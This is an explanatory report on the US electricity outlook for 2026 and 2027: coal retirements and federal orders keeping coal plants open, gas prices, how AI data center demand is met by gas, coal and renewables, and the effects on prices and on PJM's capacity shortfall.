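Owners plan to retire 13 gigawatts of coal capacity by the end of 2027, according to EIA. These closures explain only part of the decline in coal generation, which is 86 billion kWh between 2025 and 2027. If the plants would otherwise have run at half power on average, closing them all before the start of 2027 would remove 57 billion kWh from that year's generation.

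The effect in 2027 must be smaller, because the closures are spread out. S&P Global counted just over 4 gigawatts of coal retirements for 2026. If the two counts cover the same plants, about 9 gigawatts would close in 2027, and a plant that closes that December barely changes the year's total. Plants near retirement also tend to run less than average.

The remaining coal plants run less, partly because gas is cheap. Fuel is most of the cost of running a gas plant for one more hour, and an efficient plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per 1,000 kWh it generates. A coal plant that costs more to run than nearby gas plants can sit idle for weeks without closing.

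| Forecast of the gas price in 2027 | Price per million Btu | Fuel cost per 1,000 kWh at the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| February edition | $4.38 | $31 |
| October edition | $3.16 | $22 |

(The prices are for Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana that serves as the national benchmark. Most power plants pay somewhat more or less.)

A coal plant that spends $26 on fuel for the same electricity would run before the gas plant at February's gas price and after it at October's. Coal plants' costs vary, so a fall in the gas price moves only some of them behind gas plants.

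Cheap gas has added to the decline in coal generation but isn't its main cause. In February, EIA expected gas prices to rise from $3.53 in 2025 to $4.31 in 2026 and $4.38 in 2027, and it still expected coal generation to fall by 68 billion kWh over the two years. Since then, EIA has cut its 2027 gas price forecast by more than a quarter, and the estimated decline in coal has grown by only 18 billion kWh. Gas prices may not account for all of that change, because the demand forecast and other things changed too. Still, the small increase suggests that new solar and wind farms, together with coal plant closures, would have reduced coal generation substantially even if gas had become more expensive.

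EIA attributes the decline so far in 2026 to much more wind and solar capacity and to lower gas prices for power plants, which were down 9% in the second and third quarters. It expects those prices to fall another 19% in 2027. Its October edition puts US carbon dioxide emissions at 4.9 billion metric tons in 2025 and 4.8 billion in both 2026 and 2027.

### Federal orders to keep coal plants open

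The 13 gigawatts are scheduled retirements, and the federal government has stopped some earlier ones. The Energy Secretary can order a plant to stay available during an emergency, and the Trump administration has used this authority repeatedly for plants near retirement.

The best-known case is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close on May 31, 2025. Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant*, that the department issued its seventh order to keep the plant open in November 2026. A federal appeals court ruled against the department in September, finding no real emergency under the law. The department's reading of "emergency", the court wrote, "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant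 retirement as overstep*). The department has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Keeping Campbell open has cost its owner more than $300 million, the company told Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*.

The latest Campbell order runs to February 12, 2027 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter*, 2026). The department would have to issue four more orders of the same length to cover the rest of 2027, and the court case is still unresolved. It has also intervened in Indiana (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026) and in Florida, where its order keeps one unit of the Stanton plant in Orlando available through February 28, 2027 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, 2026).

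The department says more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025, more than owners now plan to retire by the end of 2027. Planned retirements therefore do not reliably predict how many plants will close.

Keeping these plants open matters more for capacity than for generation. The orders require the plants to be available, and the Campbell order also requires the grid operator to keep costs down when deciding how much to run that plant. An old coal plant may therefore stay open but generate little while gas is cheap. It can still be valuable in a cold snap. Stanton's unit generated 66 million kWh from January 31 to February 6, 2026, an average of 394 megawatts, when Florida needed the power. At that rate, it would generate 3.5 billion kWh in a year, or less than 0.1% of US generation.

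If orders kept all 13 gigawatts of coal plants open and they ran at half power, coal would supply at most 57 billion kWh more in 2027 than if those plants had all closed before the year began. Total generation would hardly change, since keeping coal plants open wouldn't make customers use more electricity. Most of the extra coal power would replace power from gas.

### Yearly growth and the response to added load

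Two different comparisons can answer the question of which plants supply new demand. One compares generation in two years. The other compares generation in the same year with and without the added demand:

$$\text{growth} = G_{2027} - G_{2025}$$

$$\text{response} = G_{2027}^{\text{with}} - G_{2027}^{\text{without}}$$

Here $G$ is the generation from one source, such as gas. The two results can differ greatly and even have opposite signs. For example, coal generation can fall from 2025 to 2027 and still be higher in 2027 than it would have been with fewer data centers.

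Suppose a data center switches on another 100 megawatts of servers at 9 p.m. in January. Solar farms are producing nothing, wind farms are producing whatever the wind allows, and nuclear plants are already at full power, so the grid operator has to turn up a plant with spare capacity, usually a gas plant and sometimes a coal plant. A battery could supply the extra power for a few hours, but another plant would have to recharge it.

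One exception is a sunny spring day when a region may have more solar power than it can use, and operators tell some solar farms to reduce their output. A data center that increases its demand at those times can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. But a data center that runs day and night gets only some of its electricity in such hours.

Demand was unexpectedly high in the hot summer of 2026. Between the August and November editions, EIA raised its forecast of power-sector generation in 2026 by about 37 billion kWh. In the estimates above, gas accounts for 34 billion of that increase, and solar, wind and coal together for less than 3 billion. The gas figure is only suggestive evidence because it was calculated as the remainder, but it is consistent with EIA's later finding, reported by EconoTimes, that gas generation set a summer record.

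Most of that gas power came from existing plants. S&P Global projected a net increase of only 1.7 gigawatts in gas capacity in 2026, which could supply at most 15 billion kWh in a full year. Gas generation is estimated to rise by 64 billion kWh for the year.

### EIA's high-demand scenario

In a scenario published in March, EIA tested what would happen if demand grew faster than in its February forecast, with the same power plants available.

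In February, EIA expected electricity load to grow by 1.9% nationally in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. It forecast average growth of 10% a year in ERCOT and 3% in PJM, the two regions where it expected data center demand to rise fastest. It also expected strong data center growth in the central regions run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool, but slow growth in household demand kept their overall forecast growth below the national average. In Arizona and Nevada, it expected most of the data center growth to come after 2027.

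For the scenario, EIA raised demand growth rates by half in regions with significant data center development and by one percentage point elsewhere. The resulting increase in total demand is much smaller than half. In ERCOT, for example, raising annual growth from 10% to 15% makes load in 2027 about 9% higher than in the baseline. In PJM, raising it from 3% to 4.5% makes load about 3% higher.

EIA kept the capacity of every type of plant the same as in the baseline but raised the price of gas for power plants by about $0.50 per million Btu in all regions, because generators would be competing for more fuel. It then used the UPLAN model to work out which plants would run.

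| Change in generation from 2025 to 2027 (billion kWh) | February baseline | High-demand scenario | Response to the extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, United States | +29 | +123 | +94 |
| Natural gas, ERCOT only | +68 | +105 | +37 |
| Coal, United States | −68 | −37 | +31 |

Gas and coal together generate 125 billion kWh more in the scenario than in the baseline, and gas supplies three-quarters of the increase. Over the two years, gas generation grows by 7.3% instead of 1.7%, and coal generation falls by 5.0% instead of 9.3%.

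Coal generation declines between 2025 and 2027 in both cases, but it declines more slowly with the extra demand, so coal plants supply 31 billion kWh of that demand. Comparing 2027 with 2025 would not show this contribution, which is why growth and response need separate names.

The response also depends on location. In PJM, MISO and the Southeast, coal supplies more than half of the extra generation, because coal plants there have spare capacity. In ERCOT, gas plants generate an extra 37 billion kWh, which is more than the extra coal generation in the whole country.

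Some of this result follows from the assumptions. With capacity fixed, solar and wind farms can barely increase their output, so the scenario can't show whether higher demand would lead developers to build more of them. Fixing capacity is reasonable through 2027, but applying the same split to 2030 would be a mistake. The higher gas price also favors coal even in places where demand rises only slightly, so part of the 31 billion kWh is coal replacing gas rather than meeting new demand.

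The starting point is also out of date, because EIA has since cut its demand forecast for Texas, where mainly gas plants meet extra demand, and sharply lowered its forecast of gas prices. If the extra demand came mostly from PJM instead, coal's share might be larger than a quarter, but cheaper gas would tend to reduce it. Without a new model run, the split of three-quarters gas and one-quarter coal is only a rough national estimate and is unreliable for any single region.

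The scenario is also extreme for 2027, because its extra 125 billion kWh is about three times the 40 billion kWh margin suggested earlier for errors in EIA's consumption forecast.

### Whether renewables or gas "power AI"

People who say renewables power AI are usually looking at which sources' generation is growing most, while people who say gas does are usually looking at which plants run more when demand rises. Both can be right, so judging either claim requires knowing which comparison it uses and for which region.

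For Texas, IEEFA makes a careful version of the first claim. It notes that EIA expected generation in ERCOT to rise by 42.4 billion kWh through 2027, and says wind and solar will supply all of the increase. The August table supports the arithmetic, but the forecast is very different for PJM, which includes the data centers of northern Virginia.

| Change from 2025 to 2027, August edition (billion kWh) | All sources | Solar and wind | Natural gas | Coal |
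|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | +42.4 | +49.3 | +7.5 | −11.5 |
| PJM | +80.3 | +20.8 | +32.1 | +25.3 |
| MISO | +22.0 | +29.8 | +30.3 | −41.5 |
| Southeast | +18.7 | +7.0 | +19.5 | −16.7 |
| United States | +198.8 | +186.4 | +73.2 | −72.0 |

Solar and wind cover more than all of the growth in ERCOT but only about a quarter of it in PJM. Gas and coal supply 71% of PJM's growth, and coal generation rises there while falling nationally. EIA's August forecast was probably a little too high for PJM, but not by nearly enough to change this pattern. A national statement about renewables is therefore misleading when applied to a data center in Virginia.

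Some writers use a third meaning, the mix of electricity on the grid that serves a data center. In 2025, gas supplied 43% of generation in PJM, nuclear 30%, coal 18%, and solar and wind 7%. In ERCOT, gas supplied 42% and solar and wind 36%. By this measure, gas is the largest source for a typical data center in either region, but it supplies less than half of the electricity. Data centers that run on their own gas turbines get that power directly from gas.

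The effect of AI's growth is best estimated from how power plants respond to added demand. AI data centers probably account for 28 to 54 billion kWh of the increase in electricity use in 2026. If the split from EIA's scenario applies, gas plants supplied 21 to 41 billion kWh of that and coal plants 7 to 13 billion. Without the growth in AI, gas generation would have risen by 23 to 43 billion kWh in 2026 instead of 64 billion, and coal generation would have fallen by 59 to 65 billion instead of 52 billion. Solar and wind would have grown about as much as they did, because developers had started building most of those plants well before 2026.

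That last point is weaker over a longer period. If a developer can build a solar farm only because a technology company signed a contract for its power, the farm is part of the response to the company's demand. If the developer would have built it anyway and sold the power to someone else, the contract changes who pays but not what the grid generates. EIA's forecast counts the solar farm the same way in both cases, so it doesn't show how much new renewable power is due to AI companies.

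## Judging what the forecast means for prices and supply shortages

EIA expects the average residential price of electricity to rise from 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027. For a home that uses 10,500 kWh a year, that adds $105 to the annual bill in 2026 and about $50 more in 2027. EIA doesn't adjust these prices for inflation, which could offset nearly all of the 2.7% increase in 2027.

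Bills also depend on how much electricity people use. Based on the residential sales estimates given earlier, American households will spend about $20 billion more on electricity in 2026 than in 2025. About a quarter of the increase comes from using more electricity, mostly for air conditioning, and the rest from the higher price.

### Retail and wholesale prices

Utilities and other suppliers buy much of their power on wholesale markets, where prices change through the day. In its October edition, EIA forecast an average wholesale price of $52 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) in 2026 across the 11 trading hubs it tracks, 11% more than in 2025. It expected the average to fall to $49 in 2027.

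| October edition (cents per kWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential price | 17.3 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| Wholesale price | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Difference | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 |

Wholesale power accounts for more than half of the rise in the residential price in 2026 but none of the rise in 2027. This split is rough because the average price across wholesale hubs isn't what households' suppliers paid. Retail prices also lag wholesale prices, because many suppliers buy power well in advance and regulators often let utilities recover unexpected costs the following year. Some of the 2027 increase may therefore be a delayed charge for expensive power in 2026.

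The national average combines very different regional forecasts. EIA forecast that in 2026 wholesale prices would rise 41% in PJM, fall 23% at the Mid-Columbia hub in the Northwest, and stay close to 2025 levels at most other hubs.

EIA attributed the higher prices mainly to weather, naming winter storm Fern and the summer heat, especially in July, and did not name data centers as a cause. But the effects of weather and data centers can't be fully separated, because a storm raises prices more where demand from data centers has left few spare plants and the grid operator has to turn to expensive ones sooner.

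EIA's forecast for PJM suggests that weather doesn't fully explain the region's 2026 increase in wholesale prices. EIA assumed that winter temperatures would return to near average and expected natural gas to get cheaper, yet it expected PJM's wholesale price to fall by only 7% in 2027. That would reverse about a quarter of the 2026 increase and leave the price 31% above its 2025 level. Growing demand is one plausible reason, though prices in 2025 may also have been unusually low.

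### What a household bill pays for

A household electricity bill covers the energy itself, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power across a region, the local distribution lines that bring it to the house, and various taxes and programs. EIA includes upgrades to both kinds of line among the costs in residential prices. Most of the cost of a line doesn't depend on how much electricity it carries.

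In some regions, customers also pay for capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when the grid needs them, whether or not they run. PJM buys most of its capacity at auction. It accepts the cheapest offers that meet its needs, and all accepted sellers in an area get the same price. Texas has no capacity auction, and in much of the Southeast utilities own their plants and recover the cost through regulated rates.

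PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results for each delivery year, which runs from June through May:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost ($ billion) | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 10.9 | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
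| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The price of a kilowatt of capacity rises from about $11 a year in 2024/25 to $119 in 2028/29. For a home that needs three kilowatts at the busiest hour (an invented figure), the yearly cost would rise from $32 to $356. However, 2024/25 was an exceptionally cheap year, and the latest price is only about twice that of 2018/19. In 2025/26, PJM also changed how it counts capacity, so prices before and after aren't strictly comparable.

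According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, the higher capacity prices began to reach customers' new supply contracts in June 2025 and drove up retail prices in Mid-Atlantic states. The capacity price averaged about $170 per megawatt-day in calendar year 2025 and averages $305 in 2026 and $332 in 2027, so most of the remaining increase falls in 2026. The July 2026 auction won't affect bills until June 2028, after EIA's forecast ends.

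These prices explain only a small part of the increase EIA forecasts in the average US residential price. PJM's auctions cost about $6 billion more in calendar 2026 than in 2025. If homes paid 37% of that, matching their share of national electricity sales, the average US residential price would rise by about 0.14 cents per kWh, a seventh of the forecast increase. Even if data centers caused the entire rise in PJM's auction costs, most of the national price increase would have other causes. Within PJM, the same $6 billion comes to about 0.7 cents per kWh.

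### The case that data centers raise bills

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centers, Utility Dive reported. It attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to them.

The monitor gets these figures by comparing the actual auctions with hypothetical ones that leave existing and planned data centers out of the demand forecast. Data centers account for 38% of the total cost of the latest auction, which means the auction cost 62% more than it would have without them.

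Small additions to demand can be expensive because the auction price applies to all the capacity PJM buys, including plants that have run for decades. Each $1 per megawatt-day increase in that price costs about $50 million a year.

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Industrial Info Resources that the data centers aren't paying the $6.3 billion themselves and that it falls on all customers in PJM. Those customers include the data centers, which also pay for capacity, so the extra cost to everyone else must be less than $6.3 billion. The auction total also overstates what customers pay at these prices, since some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts.

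The comparison also depends on what would have happened without data centers. For example, some old plants might have closed, which would have kept capacity prices higher than the monitor estimates. But the figures leave out the higher energy and transmission costs that Bowring also blames on data centers. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, Utility Dive reported, citing the monitor's annual report. Higher capacity prices account for roughly a third of that increase.

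Customers could pay for capacity meant for data centers that never open, because PJM buys it before knowing how many will. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers, but Bowring says PJM's current rules make that impossible.

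### When growing demand lowers prices

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where electricity use grew more. They attribute this to growth spreading fixed costs over more sales.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh, so that each kWh has to cover 10 cents of them. A data center then buys another 1 billion kWh:

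$$\text{fixed cost per kWh} = \frac{\$1\text{ billion} + \text{cost of new equipment}}{11\text{ billion kWh}}$$

If the existing lines and plants can handle the data center, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kWh. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment and shares the cost among all customers, it rises to 10.9 cents. If the added spending is $100 million a year, the fixed cost per kWh stays the same, because the data center adds as much cost for each kWh it uses as existing customers already pay.

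Rhodium Group describes one state where growing demand from oil and gas operations and other businesses helped keep prices low. Utilities there made better use of existing equipment, while cheap gas and renewable power held down the cost of energy.

The Berkeley and Brattle finding doesn't prove that any particular data center will lower bills. Cheap electricity attracts large customers, so low prices may cause growth as well as result from it. A state's average price can also fall only because more of its electricity goes to big customers, who pay less per kWh than homes do. The data also end before June 2025, when PJM's high capacity prices began to reach customers.

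Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different places and times. More demand tends to lower prices where the grid has spare capacity and new customers pay for the equipment they need. It tends to raise prices where plants are scarce and slow to build, especially if an auction then pays every existing plant more. PJM has been in this latter situation since 2025. EIA's national forecast can't show which effect is larger for a given household, because that depends on local spare capacity and how regulators divide the costs.

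### Why annual demand doesn't show a shortage

A grid can have plenty of electricity over a year and still run short on one cold morning, because the risk of a shortage depends on the hours when demand is high relative to available supply.

Two hypothetical regions each use 87.6 billion kWh a year, an average of 10 gigawatts, and have a peak demand of 17 gigawatts. Annual use then grows by 10% in both. One region adds data centers that run steadily all year, and the other adds air conditioning that runs only in the hottest sixth of the year, including the peak hour.

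| | Region adding data centers | Region adding air conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in annual use (billion kWh) | 8.76 | 8.76 |
| Hours of extra use | 8,760 | 1,460 |
| Extra demand in those hours (gigawatts) | 1 | 6 |
| New peak (gigawatts) | 18 | 23 |
| Increase in peak | 6% | 35% |

Suppose two regions add the same annual electricity use, but data centers add 1 gigawatt to peak demand in the first and air conditioning adds 6 gigawatts in the second. With a 20% reserve, the first region needs 1.2 gigawatts of new plants and the second needs 7.2. For the same annual use, data centers strain the grid much less than air conditioning does, and they make better use of power lines. They strain PJM because developers want to connect so many at once.

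A flexible data center could use almost as much electricity without raising the peak. If the data centers in the example shut down or switched to backup generators for the year's 50 busiest hours, they would buy only 0.6% less electricity from the grid that year. The peak would stay at 17 gigawatts, provided those 50 hours included every hour when demand would otherwise exceed that level. PJM is developing rules along these lines, called Connect and Manage, for large new customers.

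EIA's national totals and peak demand could move in opposite directions. If the summer of 2027 is milder, as EIA assumes, some regions could use more electricity that year but have lower summer peaks.

### PJM's shortfall for 2028/29

In July, PJM (2026) announced that its latest auction had left it 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The requirement is the forecast peak multiplied by a reserve factor, as PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* explains. PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of about 166 gigawatts:

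$$166.0 \times 0.9401 = 156.0 \text{ gigawatts required}$$

PJM secured 149.2 gigawatts, including capacity that some utilities arrange outside the auction. That is less than the forecast peak because PJM counts *unforced capacity*, which is each plant's maximum output reduced to reflect how much PJM can rely on it at the riskiest times. On average, a gigawatt of maximum output counts as about 0.78 gigawatts. Measured by maximum output, PJM expects to have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak, which is below its target of 20%.

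The target is meant to limit shortages to one event in ten years. Missing it raises the risk of having to cut customers off, but PJM says it doesn't necessarily mean the grid will fail to meet demand in 2028/29.

The shortfall would disappear if the forecast peak were about 7.3 gigawatts, or 4.4%, lower. Forecasts that include many unbuilt data centers can easily be wrong by that much. In August, EIA cut its forecast of Texas's annual load in 2027 by 8% in a single revision, although peaks and annual totals don't always change together.

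Year-to-year changes in PJM's requirement can also be a misleading guide to demand and shortages. The requirement rose by 3.6 gigawatts from the previous auction, but only about 1.3 gigawatts came from higher forecast demand, and the rest came from a higher reserve factor. PJM also gave existing plants more credit for reliability, which added to supply, and the shortfall grew by 0.3 gigawatts.

New plants and upgrades to existing ones added just 0.5 gigawatts. PJM had blamed the previous year's shortfall on surging data center demand and supply chain problems. Developers also had little time to build, because the latest auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more.

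A price cap kept the price at $325. PJM and the region's governors had agreed on the cap, and federal regulators had approved it. PJM estimates that without the cap, and with the same offers, the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 more megawatts. Even buying every megawatt on offer would have left PJM about 5.6 gigawatts short. In this auction, the cap saved customers a lot of money with little loss of reliability.

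Over time, the cap could discourage investment in new plants, as PJM warns. The cap also makes the auction price a poor guide to scarcity. The price fell 2.5% from the previous auction even though the shortfall grew. While the price is at the cap, growth in data center demand can worsen the shortage without raising the price.

Higher prices for one year may not be enough to get power plants built. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites a May report in which PJM concluded that its market, as designed, can't secure enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year. PJM planned a special purchase of capacity to reduce the shortfall and scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026.

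### NERC's assessments

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) checks each season whether the grids in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico can meet peak demand. In its assessment for winter 2026–27, released on November 18, NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions but puts none at high risk, according to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*. It puts Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast at elevated risk, meaning that they could have trouble in unusually difficult conditions.

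Electricity supply depends on gas pipelines and transmission lines as well as power plants. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reports that limits on these could cause shortages during extreme weather in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England. A gas plant that can't get fuel on a freezing night can't generate electricity when it's needed, however much it generates over the year.

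NERC considers the grid better prepared than it was a year earlier. For the winter of 2025–26, it expected peak demand to rise by 20 gigawatts and resources by only 9.4 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. The small rise in resources partly reflected an accounting change that helped cut the wind contribution NERC counted by 14 gigawatts. NERC still expected every region to have enough supply for a normal winter peak. It also found no high-risk regions in summer 2026, though analysts considered this a temporary reprieve, according to *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026).

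NERC's ten-year outlook is more worrying. In the edition released in January 2026, NERC projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts and winter peak demand by 245, POWER Magazine reported. The summer figure was 69% higher than in the previous edition. These projections come from forecasts the industry compiled in mid-2025, before EIA cut its forecasts for Texas, and they may include data centers that developers will never build.

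The 224 gigawatts of growth in peak demand that NERC forecasts over ten years averages about 22 gigawatts a year, while the growth EIA forecasts for 2027 is equivalent to about 7 gigawatts of constant use. The figures cover different areas and periods, and NERC's measures peaks while EIA's measures annual use, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. EIA's forecast of 1.5% growth isn't evidence against NERC's warning, and that warning doesn't show that the country will run short of electricity in 2027.

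Local studies give a clearer idea of when a shortage might begin. New York's grid operator expects the state to be about 225 megawatts short in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).
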